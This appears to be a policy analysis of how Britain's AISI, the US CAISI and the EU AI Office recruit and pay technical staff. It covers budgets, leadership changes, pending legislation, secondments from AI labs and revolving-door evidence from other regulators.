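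Irving's account, *Reflections on AISI*, supports this reading. He calls AISI his favourite job to date and praises his colleagues, the access to senior decision makers and the chance to turn research into policy, but he does not mention pay. When he left DeepMind, he expected to give up technical safety research because he thought most of it belonged inside the labs. He now calls that "a bad take". He writes that some work does need a lab's full access to its newest models, but that the labs' safety teams pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies and independent researchers can try others.

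M, the pay a candidate would give up for the mission, is only her own estimate, and Irving's change of mind shows that it can be wrong. Lab researchers who share his old view will set M too low and turn down jobs they would have liked. An overseer can correct some of these errors by publishing good research and letting former lab employees describe the work. This costs much less than matching a lab's salary, though it will not persuade people who know the job well and still prefer the lab.

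Irving is now leaving, for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a non-profit research organisation. He will continue to advise AISI. Brigit Goebelbecker, AISI's strategy principal, left to become chief executive of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, in October 2026. Neither move is to a frontier lab, and a higher salary would not have resolved Irving's family reasons for leaving.

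Two departures are weak evidence about a staff of hundreds. AISI's main page about itself gives its headcount but not its turnover. Turnover would matter most here, because a fast-growing body can lose many experienced people while its headcount keeps rising. If AISI doubled its staff in a year but lost a fifth of the original staff, only 40 per cent of its people at the end would have been there for more than a year.

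AISI has also had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ. He was appointed in September 2025, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in Transformer, a news site on AI policy. Britain has not found a permanent director quickly either, though it has kept the same interim director.

### The United States: a small budget and no vacancies

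CAISI has about $15 million for 2026. Congress provides $10 million, and the rest is half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology upgrades at federal agencies. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, counts only the money from Congress and puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of AISI's, while Transformer includes the loan and puts it at about a sixth.

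The loan is a poor way to pay for permanent staff because their salaries continue after it runs out. If Congress did not replace the money, CAISI would have to cut a third of its spending. CAISI can use the loan to buy computing or hire people for a year or two.

CAISI's exact headcount is unclear. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, so if AISI has 200 people, CAISI has fewer than 67. CAISI's budget covers at most 42 technical employees at the GS-15 cap, which suggests a staff of a few dozen.

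Transformer describes CAISI's small staff as widely thought to include some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its best-known member is Paul Christiano, who led research on AI alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. An agency on the ordinary federal pay scale can therefore attract a few excellent people, but it is much less clear that it could attract a hundred or replace the ones it has.

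CAISI was not hiring in the autumn of 2026. By then the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "Super Intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, lists no openings on any of the center's six teams, which include those that test models for cyber attacks and for chemical and biological dangers.

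NIST does not explain why. A pause in hiring is not always a sign of trouble, and AISI's careers page has also shown no open technical posts at times. At CAISI, however, the budget seems the most likely cause. OPM's waiver for technical AI jobs already gives CAISI considerable hiring freedom, but that is of little use if it has no money for new salaries.

CAISI has an office in downtown San Francisco, which helps it recruit from the labs because not every hire has to move to Washington. But its employees must be US citizens, while AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality. Many AI researchers in the US are foreign, so the citizenship rule excludes a large share of candidates, whatever the pay.

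### Three leaders in four months

In April 2026 the government chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, but he lasted four days. Transformer reports that the White House stepped in to remove him, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributes his removal to his ties to the company.

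The Commerce Department described it differently. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction while he was still completing the joining process. The accounts differ over whether Burns had started and who made the decision, but they agree that he was willing to do the job and that the government changed its mind.

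His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall resigned in July after about three months, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, also took over as acting director of CAISI. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant in early November.

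CAISI was losing influence during the same months. When the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, CAISI seems to have tested a model only days before Anthropic had to take it offline. Transformer reports that the results had little effect on the decision, which senior officials and business leaders fought over. In May the Commerce Department removed a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and by August members of Congress were asking why.

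Then the White House began to take more direct control. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that three senior CAISI officials would move there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

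Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass it or the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen. Nobody has to listen to CAISI, so it benefits from having the president's advisers as its managers, but its test results become less credible if those advisers decide which ones to release.

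### Which of these troubles could money have prevented?

More money would probably have helped CAISI most with its lack of vacancies. It might also have prevented some of the departures the Associated Press mentions, although the AP doesn't say how many people left or why. For both problems, CAISI would have needed a larger budget before it needed a pay-scale exemption.

Burns, by contrast, met the model's condition for taking a government job, because the salary, the mission and his later prospects together were worth more to him than staying at a lab. The government then turned him away, so higher pay would not have changed the outcome.

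His removal could still make later recruitment more expensive. Someone who leaves a lab for an overseer may have to give up unvested shares, and will be less willing to do so if she could lose the new job within a week because of where she used to work. A contract that guaranteed a year's pay after early dismissal would reduce the risk, but it would not help if the government refused to appoint people from a particular lab. Such a refusal would hurt recruitment because so few labs train people at the frontier.

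Fall's resignation is harder to classify. If his appointment was always temporary, he left roughly on schedule, and the failure was that nobody was ready to succeed him. A higher salary might have attracted more candidates, but the previous choice had been available at the existing salary, so pay does not look like the main difficulty.

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and its safety and security committee. He remains a senior technical adviser at CAISI, but he has withdrawn from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, which are CAISI's central task.

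Nothing suggests that he moved for money, but even apart from pay, CAISI would have struggled to compete with the new post. A board member can question a lab's decisions while the lab is making them, whereas CAISI can give a lab test results that no law requires it to act on. For someone who cares mainly about making AI safe, the lab's offer may now be the better way to do that, as well as the better paid.

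The same problem affects recruits with no public profile. For the new PhD in the earlier example, the Federal Reserve Board's pay lowered the value she had to place on the mission to take the job by $44,100 a year. If she learned that CAISI couldn't publish its reports and that officials ignored its tests, the mission might lose more than that amount in value to her. She would then be less likely to join than before, even with the higher salary.

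### What the bills in Congress would change

The most generous proposal for CAISI was the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would have let CAISI pay technical experts above the General Schedule. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, it would also have authorised $100 million a year. The draft would have had CAISI license private auditors of AI developers, and this new work would have required many of the extra staff.

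The pay clause and the funding clause work much better together. A budget of $100 million would cover a hundred specialists at $500,000 each and leave $34.4 million for computing, contractors and everyone else. With the pay clause but today's budget, CAISI could employ 22 such specialists and would have no money for anything else. With the $100 million but no pay clause, it could in theory employ 284 people at the GS-15 cap, if that many good candidates would accept.

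An authorisation only permits Congress to provide the money later. In 2002, the SEC received the power to raise pay months before it found the funds. CAISI does not have even an authorisation, because nobody has introduced the draft as a bill. Transformer reports that a dispute over how far the draft should override state AI laws all but ended its chances in this Congress.

Its supporters then tried to add more funding to a smaller bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026. They were blocked by a procedural rule that a bill may not give an agency more than a ceiling set by the House Committee on Appropriations, which was $20 million for CAISI. The bill now provides that amount, which is less than the $27 million the administration has requested for 2027. At the GS-15 cap, $20 million would pay for 56 technical employees instead of 42.

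The bill would also write CAISI's existence and duties into law, which might do more for recruitment than the extra $5 million. An administration can now reorganise CAISI or take away its tasks without asking Congress, and a candidate who plans to stay for several years has to consider that risk. A statute would make the job less likely to disappear, though it would not have protected Burns or kept the reports public unless it specifically covered those matters.

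The bill would also order a study of moving CAISI out of NIST, and some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State. A move could change whom CAISI answers to and which computers and classified information it can use. Those departments also pay most of their civilian office staff on the General Schedule, so Congress would still have to write a pay clause to raise CAISI salaries.

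Bills that focus on an overseer's powers can easily leave out authority over pay and hiring. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026, a proposal to regulate frontier AI, contained no hiring authority. A new regulator in an ordinary department starts under civil-service rules by default. This would also be true under the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act, all proposed in late 2026, unless the final text gave the regulator its own powers over pay and hiring. Adding those powers later can be slow. The Department of Homeland Security took seven years to turn its authority over cyber security pay into a working system.

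OpenAI has, unexpectedly, asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and backing. This is some evidence that labs won't always try to keep their overseer underfunded. But CAISI can't order OpenAI to do anything, and the company might feel differently about funding a regulator that could block its models.

### The EU AI Office: strong powers on ordinary contracts

The AI Office is part of DG CONNECT, the European Commission's directorate-general for digital policy. Since August 2025, EU law has placed duties on companies that release new general-purpose AI models, a category that includes the frontier labs' products. The Office spent the following year helping companies comply. It gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

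The European Commission says it can evaluate models, demand information, require a company to take corrective measures and impose penalties. AISI and CAISI, by contrast, depend on the labs' consent for almost everything they see.

The Office has to exercise these powers with staff on standard EU terms. In July, the European Commission (2026) called for applicants for about 40 contract staff openings it expects during 2027. The roles are technology specialists, legal officers and operations specialists in function group IV, the highest of the EU's four groups for contract staff, and paralegals in group III.

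EU staff rules set the pay for each group and grade. The Office can consider a recruit's experience when assigning a grade, but it has no equivalent of AISI's allowance for scarce technical skills, so an engineer who understands frontier models earns the same as a lawyer at the same grade. Employees pay EU tax instead of national income tax on their salaries, and those who move from another country usually receive a 16 per cent expatriation allowance. These benefits make the terms better than the basic salary suggests, but neither comes close to making up for the shares a lab offers.

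The contracts also limit how long people can stay. The July call offers posts as "contract staff for auxiliary tasks", and the EU's employment rules bar anyone from working for an institution on such contracts for more than six years in total. A specialist who joins in 2027 will have to leave by 2033 or win a different kind of post, regardless of her performance. If she needs two years to become fully productive, as examiners at the SEC did, the Office will get at most four years of work at that level.

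Six years is longer than many AI researchers stay in one job, so the limit may not often force people out. It still makes the Office less attractive to the people it most wants to keep, those who have turned down the labs and would like to make a career of oversight.

Hiring is slow as well. Someone who applied in July 2026 for one of the 2027 openings could start in January 2027 at the earliest, and perhaps as late as December, while the labs' candidates are used to waiting a week. Contract staff must also normally be citizens of an EU country, which excludes most of the Americans and Britons at the frontier labs' main offices.

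### Does the AI Office have enough people?

The AI Office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, which reports a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Most of the safety unit's staff have a technical background, particularly in cyber security. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports a combined staff of 71 for the safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit. These two units do most of the enforcement, and the rest of the Office works on other matters, such as support for AI and robotics research.

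The AI Office has grown more slowly than it planned. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of that year. That would have brought it to at least 160 if all 35 had joined and nobody had left, but Virkkunen later put the figure at "more than 140". The Office may have failed to fill posts, lost staff or both.

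The Office has still attracted some strong candidates. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two early rounds, and the first member of the safety unit was Jan Brauner, a researcher who came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND rather than from a lab. The Office may find it easier to recruit from universities, where salaries are closer to its own, than from the companies it now supervises.

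The 40 openings for 2027 would bring the two enforcement units to 111 people if every one were a new post and nobody left, but some recruits may replace departing staff. It is unclear how many of the 40 will be engineers, since only one of the four job profiles is technical.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Office as significantly under-resourced for its duties. It cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommends having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Even on the optimistic count, the Office would need another 49 people after 2027 to reach that number. The recommendation is an outside estimate, not a measured requirement, but the work will increase. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, so the Office will become responsible for enforcing the rules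 on these older models while many of its new recruits are still learning the job.

Lawfare compares the AI Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team was larger and could draw on people with years of experience in competition cases. The Office can borrow similarly experienced lawyers, who know how to build a case and defend it in court, but the Commission has few people who know how to test a frontier model because it had little reason to employ them before.

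The ECB sets its own conditions of employment, which is a precedent for offering better terms, but it is an independent institution under the EU treaties, while the AI Office is a small part of a Commission department. To get the same freedom, the Office would probably have to become a separate body with its own employment rules, or the EU would have to change its staff rules to allow special pay for scarce technical skills. A large allowance on the British model would be a smaller change than full independence but would still need new legislation.

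The table compares the three bodies in late 2026. AISI has more than twice as many technical staff as the AI Office's whole safety unit, though AISI cannot compel labs to do anything, while the AI Office can demand their documents and fine them.

| | AISI (Britain) | CAISI (United States) | AI Office (European Union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay freedom | Partial: an allowance on top of civil-service pay, up to £145,000 in total | Little: federal pay caps apply, with limited exceptions | Very little: EU staff rules set pay by group and grade |
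| Hiring freedom | Class approvals waive open competition within limits; almost any nationality for technical posts | OPM waives most hiring rules for technical AI jobs until 2028; US citizens only | EU selection rules; normally EU citizens only |
| Money | £66 million a year | About $15 million in 2026, a third of it from a loan | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | Hundreds, including more than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's number | More than 140, with 71 in the two enforcement units |
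| Legal powers over labs | None; labs cooperate voluntarily | None; labs cooperate voluntarily | Can demand information, evaluate models, require changes and impose fines |

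## Can staff lent by the labs supply what salaries cannot?

In a secondment, an employer lends someone to another organisation for a fixed term and expects her to return. A lab that lent an engineer to an AI overseer could keep paying her, so she would keep her salary and also her shares, which a pay-scale exemption cannot provide. In the simple model of who accepts a public job, her public pay P would equal the lab's offer L, so she would join if the mission and her later prospects had a combined value to her of at least zero (M + F ≥ 0).

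But the lab could refuse to lend anyone, or choose whom to lend and for how long, and it would be paying them to work for someone else. US law also bars nearly all the frontier labs from using the best-established lending route.

### Who can lend, and who pays

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets US federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and some non-profits. Borrowed staff usually remain employees of their home institution. The agency and the institution negotiate who pays, and either can end the loan at any time. Companies, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, cannot take part, according to *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank. OpenAI might qualify through its non-profit arm, depending on which part of the organisation employs the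 person. METR and Redwood Research, non-profits that study the risks of advanced models, probably qualify.

An agency that wants a lab's employee has to use another route. It can appoint her as an expert or consultant, or hire her under Schedule A, which has a category for exchanges with industry. It can also designate her a special government employee, a status for people who expect to work for the government no more than 130 days a year. Federal employees ordinarily may not take pay from anyone else for their government work, so the route determines whether the lab can keep paying her.

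| Route | Open to lab employees? | Can the lab keep paying her? | Longest stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPA assignment | No | – | Two years, plus two more |
| Unpaid expert or consultant | Yes | Yes | Two years, or no limit if she works only when needed |
| Special government employee | Yes | Yes | 130 days a year |
| Schedule A industry exchange | Yes | Only if she is also a special government employee | Four years |
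| US Tech Force | Yes | No, the agency pays | Two years |
| British inward secondment | Yes | Yes | Usually two years |
| EU seconded national expert | No | – | Usually four years |

The unpaid-expert route is the only US one in the table that lets a lab lend an engineer full-time for a year and keep paying her. But these experts may not do the work of an agency's regular employees or fill in during staff shortages. CAISI's regular employees test models, so its lawyers might well object to a borrowed engineer doing the same. Special government employees may do that work, but they are limited to 130 days, about half a working year.

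Congress already solved this problem for the Pentagon in the defence authorisation act for 2017, which lets it borrow staff from companies. Mahmood proposes extending that power to AI jobs across the government. The Institute for Law & AI suggests opening the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) to companies that employ AI security experts, with safeguards against undue influence.

The US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025, is closer to a hiring programme than a lending one. It places cohorts of 1,000 fellows in federal agencies for one or two years, under managers from the private sector. OpenAI and Google are among its company partners, which can put employees forward and have agreed to consider former fellows for jobs. That agreement raises F, and the Tech Force drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, according to Mahmood. Mahmood wants Congress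 to provide $50 million to cover a third of the fellows' pay, which implies an average salary of about $150,000. At that salary the government can hire many capable junior engineers, but few people a frontier lab is trying to keep.

NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a December 2025 call for experts, mentions guest researchers and collaborations with non-profits as well as federal jobs. It gives no terms and doesn't name any lab as a lender of staff.

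A British department can borrow a company's employee under a contract with the company, which usually keeps her on its payroll and recovers some or all of the cost from the department. Full reimbursement would leave AISI paying a frontier-lab salary, so a lab lending it staff would have to bear most of the cost.

The European Commission's seconded national experts come mainly from member states' public administrations, which keep paying their salaries while the Commission adds an allowance. Universities and non-profit research bodies can lend staff as an exception, but ordinary companies cannot. The AI Office could therefore borrow a tester from a national cyber security agency but not from Google DeepMind.

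### Have the labs lent anyone?

There is no well-known case of a frontier lab lending an employee to AISI, CAISI or the AI Office. The lab veterans who have joined overseers, such as Irving, Leung and Christiano, were ordinary recruits. Overseers do not routinely publish the names of their guest researchers and secondees, so some loans may have gone unreported. Figures on borrowed staff therefore have to come from an agency that borrows from universities.

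### The National Science Foundation's rotators

The National Science Foundation (NSF) funds about a quarter of federally supported basic research at US universities. It borrows working scientists, known as rotators, to help choose which projects to fund. Most come under the IPA. IPA rotators made up about 12 per cent of NSF's workforce and 17 per cent of its staff costs between 2008 and 2017, according to GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018). They were a larger share of the scientific staff, about a quarter in 2016, according to *NSF Intergovernmental Personnel*, a presentation published by COGR, an association of research institutions.

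On those figures a rotator cost about half as much again as the average for everyone else, but everyone else includes clerical staff. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Cost Associated with NSF's Use of Intergovernmental Personnel Act Assignees* (2013) made a fairer comparison, with permanent employees in similar posts. It found that 184 full-time rotators cost an extra $6.7 million a year, or about $36,400 each:

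- $20,700 for higher salaries and benefits
- $7,800 for temporary living costs and relocation
- $5,900 for trips to keep up their own research
- $1,800 for lost consulting income
- $200 for state taxes

The salary figure is probably somewhat too high, because the auditors added up the excess for every rotator who earned more than the average permanent employee but subtracted nothing for those who earned less.

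For the best-paid rotators, the IPA works much like a pay-scale exemption. In 2017, 63 of the 162 rotators earned more than the $187,000 maximum for senior federal executives, averaging $224,000. More than half of the 63 worked in the computing or engineering directorates. NSF could afford this because academic salaries are not far above federal ones. A senior engineer at a frontier lab earns $365,300 more than the GS-15 cap. If CAISI had to reimburse that difference, one engineer would add as much cost as ten of the rotators in the 2013 audit, or about seven after adjusting for inflation.

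NSF now makes home institutions pay 10 per cent of a new rotator's salary and benefits. Universities have a reason to accept, because rotators come back knowing how NSF awards grants. A lab might agree to pay part of a lent engineer's salary for a similar reason, but it ought to worry the overseer that the engineer would return to the lab knowing how the overseer tests models.

We know much less about what NSF gets for its money. The 2013 audit found that nobody at NSF was responsible for measuring the rotators' effect on the agency, and GAO found in 2018 that NSF had still not fully evaluated it. NSF says rotators bring fresh perspectives and close ties to researchers, which is plausible. But NSF said in 2013 that it still struggled to attract leading researchers, even with uncapped pay.

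NSF also let rotators run much of the agency. OPM's guidance allows borrowed staff to lead projects and assign work, but not to rate, reward or discipline federal employees. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025) found that, contrary to this guidance, 27 rotators held supervisory posts in October 2024. They included six of the eight assistant directors, who head the research directorates, and half of the 36 division directors. Roughly half of NSF's staff reported to one of the 27, directly or through other managers.

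In a 2025 memo, NSF's leaders announced that they would move rotators out of key leadership posts, according to AIP, which publishes science policy news. They also planned to reduce the temporary workforce, including rotators, from 368 people to 70 positions, a cut of 81 per cent, according to E&E News' *NSF initiates more layoffs amid major agency shake-up*. NSF's whole workforce shrank by 18.3 per cent between September 2024 and October 2025, according to Eos' *After Restructuring, NSF Wants to Hire More Staff but Reduce Solicitations*. Although the 81 per cent cut was only a plan, the figures suggest that borrowed staff are among the first to go when a government makes cuts. An overseer that relied on secondees could lose most of its expertise in one budget round.

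### How much work does a one-year loan yield?

A secondee needs clearance, equipment and time to learn how her hosts work. If this takes three months of a one-year loan, nine months are left for full work. If the overseer reimburses a $562,500 pay package in full, it is paying at a rate of $750,000 per year of full work.

The table assumes the same three-month delay for loans of different lengths. The last two columns show what an overseer would need in order to have ten secondees working at full capacity at any time.

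| Length of loan | Months of full work | Share of time lost | Secondees in post | New secondees each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 3 | 50% | 20 | 40 |
| One year | 9 | 25% | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Two years | 21 | 12.5% | 11.4 | 5.7 |
| Four years | 45 | 6% | 10.7 | 2.7 |

Permanent staff have to train these newcomers. CAISI had slightly over 20 employees when the Institute for Law & AI studied it. With one-year loans, it would be training more than one newcomer a year for every two of its own staff.

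Three months is also optimistic for classified work. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more. The overseer could complete the clearance before the loan began, but it would then have to choose its secondee up to a year ahead and hope the lab did not change its mind.

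Secondees may also want time to keep their skills current. NSF lets staff spend up to 50 working days a year, about a fifth of the working year, on their own research, and 93 per cent of the rotators in the 2013 audit used the scheme. With the same allowance, a one-year secondee who lost three months at the start would give the overseer only about 60 per cent of a year's work.

### Which jobs suit a secondee?

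Loans work best when they produce something the overseer can keep using after the person leaves. A lab engineer could build software that runs a model through a set of tasks and records what it does, or teach colleagues how developers train and monitor their models. If permanent testers use her software for several years, the three months lost at the start hardly matter. She can do this work without seeing any company's unreleased model, and her colleagues can check the software for anything that would favour her employer.

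An employee on loan from a lab is badly placed to judge a model from her own lab or a rival. US criminal law bars federal employees, including special government employees, from taking a substantial part in a matter that would directly affect their outside employer's finances. Because there are so few frontier labs, delaying a rival's release could help her lab as much as approving its own model would. When Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, he withdrew from all of CAISI's model evaluations, not only those of OpenAI's models.

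Rival labs might also object. AISI and CAISI see unreleased models only because companies agree to show them, and a company could reasonably refuse if a competitor's employee worked there. The Institute for Law & AI recommends "ethical walls", which keep certain information and decisions away from people with a conflict of interest, but these would be hard to maintain in a team of twenty.

Confidentiality also limits what a lent employee can tell the overseer. Her lab's unpublished methods are usually trade secrets, and she needs its permission to reveal them. The overseer would get her skills and judgement, but perhaps not the inside knowledge that made it want a lab employee.

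### A reserve for emergencies

The Institute for Law & AI proposes using outside experts only in a crisis, such as the theft of a frontier model or an AI-assisted cyberattack. It argues that employing hundreds of permanent specialists at market salaries would cost too much and break federal pay limits, and that people working at the frontier usually have the most current knowledge.

Its solution is a National AI Reserve Corps. An office in a federal agency would recruit people from labs, universities and non-profits, obtain their clearances in advance, and train them together, perhaps twice a year. Reservists would stay in their ordinary jobs until the government called them up as special government employees for days or weeks at a time. The government could pay them at General Schedule rates, and their employers could make up the difference. They would have job protection like that of military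 reservists. Mahmood proposes a comparable part-time reserve, beginning with a $100 million programme at the Pentagon.

Training such a reserve of 300 people for ten days a year, paid at the GS-15 cap, would cost about $2.3 million, plus at least $1.5 million once for clearances. Employing 300 permanent specialists at $1 million each would cost about $347 million a year with overhead, which is far beyond CAISI's budget. But the permanent staff would test models every day, while the reservists would mostly be at their own jobs.

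Clearing people in advance removes most of the delay that makes short loans inefficient, but it does not guarantee that they will come. The reserve would shrink most in emergencies that affect several labs at once. Suppose that 20 members of a 100-person reserve work at each of three labs and the other 40 work elsewhere. If a crisis hits one lab and it keeps its people, the government still has 80 reservists. If attackers exploit a weakness common to all three labs' models, all three will want their security staff that same week, and the government may have only 40.

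The Institute for Law & AI recognises that lenders may refuse to release people in a crisis. Job protection would stop a lab from punishing an engineer who left to help the government, but she might prefer to stay, believing she could do more good there. If the fault is in her own lab's model, she may be right. The government would then need someone independent to check the lab's account of what went wrong, which rules out the lab's own employees.

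A legal duty to report for service, like the one military reservists have, would make the call-up more reliable but would probably put off volunteers. Some lab employees have accepted such a duty. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time reserve officers, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer. But their job was to advise the Army on technology, not to investigate their employers.

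A safer plan would rely on the 40 reservists from outside the labs and treat anyone the labs released as extra help. Federally funded research centres such as RAND and MITRE already employ many people with clearances, and the IPA allows these centres, universities and non-profits to lend staff. Few of these people know the labs' latest unpublished methods, but their employers are less likely to need them back in the same week. The reservists would still need permanent officials to direct them, but 40 reservists would outnumber CAISI's staff by almost two to one, based on the Institute for Law & AI's count.

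## Does movement of staff between overseer and industry bias oversight?

An engineer on loan from a lab has an obvious conflict of interest, but a permanent official can also have one if she came from a lab or hopes to join one. Evidence from other fields is mixed. US patent examiners favoured law firms that later hired them. At the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, lawyers who later moved to specialist law firms had been tougher than their colleagues. Higher public pay would make a later lab job less tempting, but it would probably have to come close to lab pay to remove the temptation.

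### Two accounts of the revolving door

In one account, usually called capture, officials go easy on firms that may hire them. This requires no explicit deal, so a whistleblower has nothing to expose. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that officials can see whom firms have hired in the past and act accordingly.

According to the rival human capital hypothesis, firms hire former officials for their skill, and officials show skill by being strict. In a variant called regulatory schooling, officials also favour complicated rules, which make their own knowledge more valuable.

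Both accounts start from the gap between the lab's offer, L, and public pay, P. Let c be the change in an official's chance of a lab job if she is stricter. For each year she would spend in that job:

**Expected career gain from strictness = c × (L − P)**

The capture account makes c negative, and the human capital account makes it positive. The table shows how each sign would affect her conduct before she leaves.

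| | Capture | Human capital |
|---|---|---|
| Years before she leaves | Lenient | Strict |
| Firms she treats differently | Likely employers | None in particular |
| Years when firms are hiring | More lenient than usual | Stricter than usual |
| After she has accepted a job | May avoid upsetting her new employer | Has less reason to impress anyone |

A drop in enforcement just before an official leaves therefore fits both accounts. The official's earlier years are more informative, especially if researchers can compare how the official treated likely employers and other firms.

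### Patent examiners: favours for likely employers

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) made that comparison with 1.02 million US patent applications. Law firms file most applications on inventors' behalf and like to hire former examiners. The patent office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical speciality, so examiners cannot pick easy ones from a firm they like.

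Patent examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them. The result held in comparisons of each examiner's decisions across firms, so it is not simply that generous examiners were more likely to leave. The patents granted to those firms also seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them 21 to 27 per cent less often than others.

An examiner might have favoured a firm because she admired its work and later joined it for the same reason. Three further results make this less likely:

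- Examiners also granted 6.2 to 11 per cent more patents to other firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer.
- Those who later left favoured firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to look for work, while those who stayed did not.
- The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners.

### SEC lawyers and bank regulators: signs of skill

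deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 SEC trial lawyers through 284 civil cases about false accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC won, whether prosecutors brought a parallel criminal case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

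Lawyers who left for private firms won higher damages than the rest, but their cases did not differ in the likelihood of criminal proceedings or of a charge against the chief executive. The pattern was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC, where an SEC lawyer's skills are worth most. An increase from the median to the 75th percentile in this specialisation was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, a 6.8 per cent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive.

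Some results pointed the other way. Damages were lower when the defending law firms employed many former SEC lawyers. Lawyers in their last year at the SEC were less likely to charge the chief executive, though the researchers found no clear change when they compared 15 departing lawyers with their own earlier records. None of the lawyers joined a firm they had litigated against.

The study's main weakness is that it covers only cases the SEC filed. A lawyer who wanted to favour a firm could do so more safely by dropping an investigation than by losing in court, and the SEC does not publish the investigations it drops. The patent study does not have this gap because it includes rejected applications.

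Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used about 35,000 online CVs to trace the careers of US bank regulators. If regulators won bank jobs by being lenient, fewer should leave for banks when enforcement is strict. Lucca and colleagues found that more left. This is weak evidence about individual conduct, because a bank in trouble with its supervisor needs people who understand supervision, however lenient or strict they were. The researchers call the test "admittedly naïve".

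Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that financial firms became less risky in the quarter after they hired a former regulator. The firms also paid these recruits a premium. According to a summary of the paper, risk did not fall when the recruit came from an agency that did not regulate the firm. Some firms may have hired a former supervisor because they had already decided to become safer, but even then they were paying for expertise, since a firm that wanted only protection would have had little reason to cut its risks.

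### Why the studies disagree

*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) provides evidence of leniency at the SEC. Highly paid federal employees may not contact their former agency on behalf of others for a year after they leave. SEC staff were exempt until 2013. Once the rule covered them, enforcement by attorneys above the salary threshold rose. The capture account predicts this, because the rule had worsened those attorneys' outside job prospects.

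The finding is compatible with that of deHaan and colleagues because the two studies measure different decisions. Lawyers who join specialist firms may be tougher than average in court, while the hope of such a job still reduces the number of cases lawyers bring.

*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues that the effects of staff movement vary between agencies. One likely reason is that agencies differ in how closely other people check an official's work. Patent supervisors have to approve junior examiners' decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a "rubber stamp". An SEC trial lawyer, by contrast, works in public before a judge, with colleagues and sometimes the press watching.

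If so, secrecy would make an AI overseer more vulnerable to bias. It would also weaken testers' incentive to show skill. CAISI has had to stop publishing its assessments, so when a tester finds a serious flaw, the only lab sure to learn of her work is the one it embarrasses.

### Who leaves in a boom?

Movement between an overseer and industry can damage oversight even if every official is impartial. *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2013) models workers of differing ability who choose between banking and regulation. Regulation offers benefits besides pay, such as the satisfaction of public service, but banks reward ability more.

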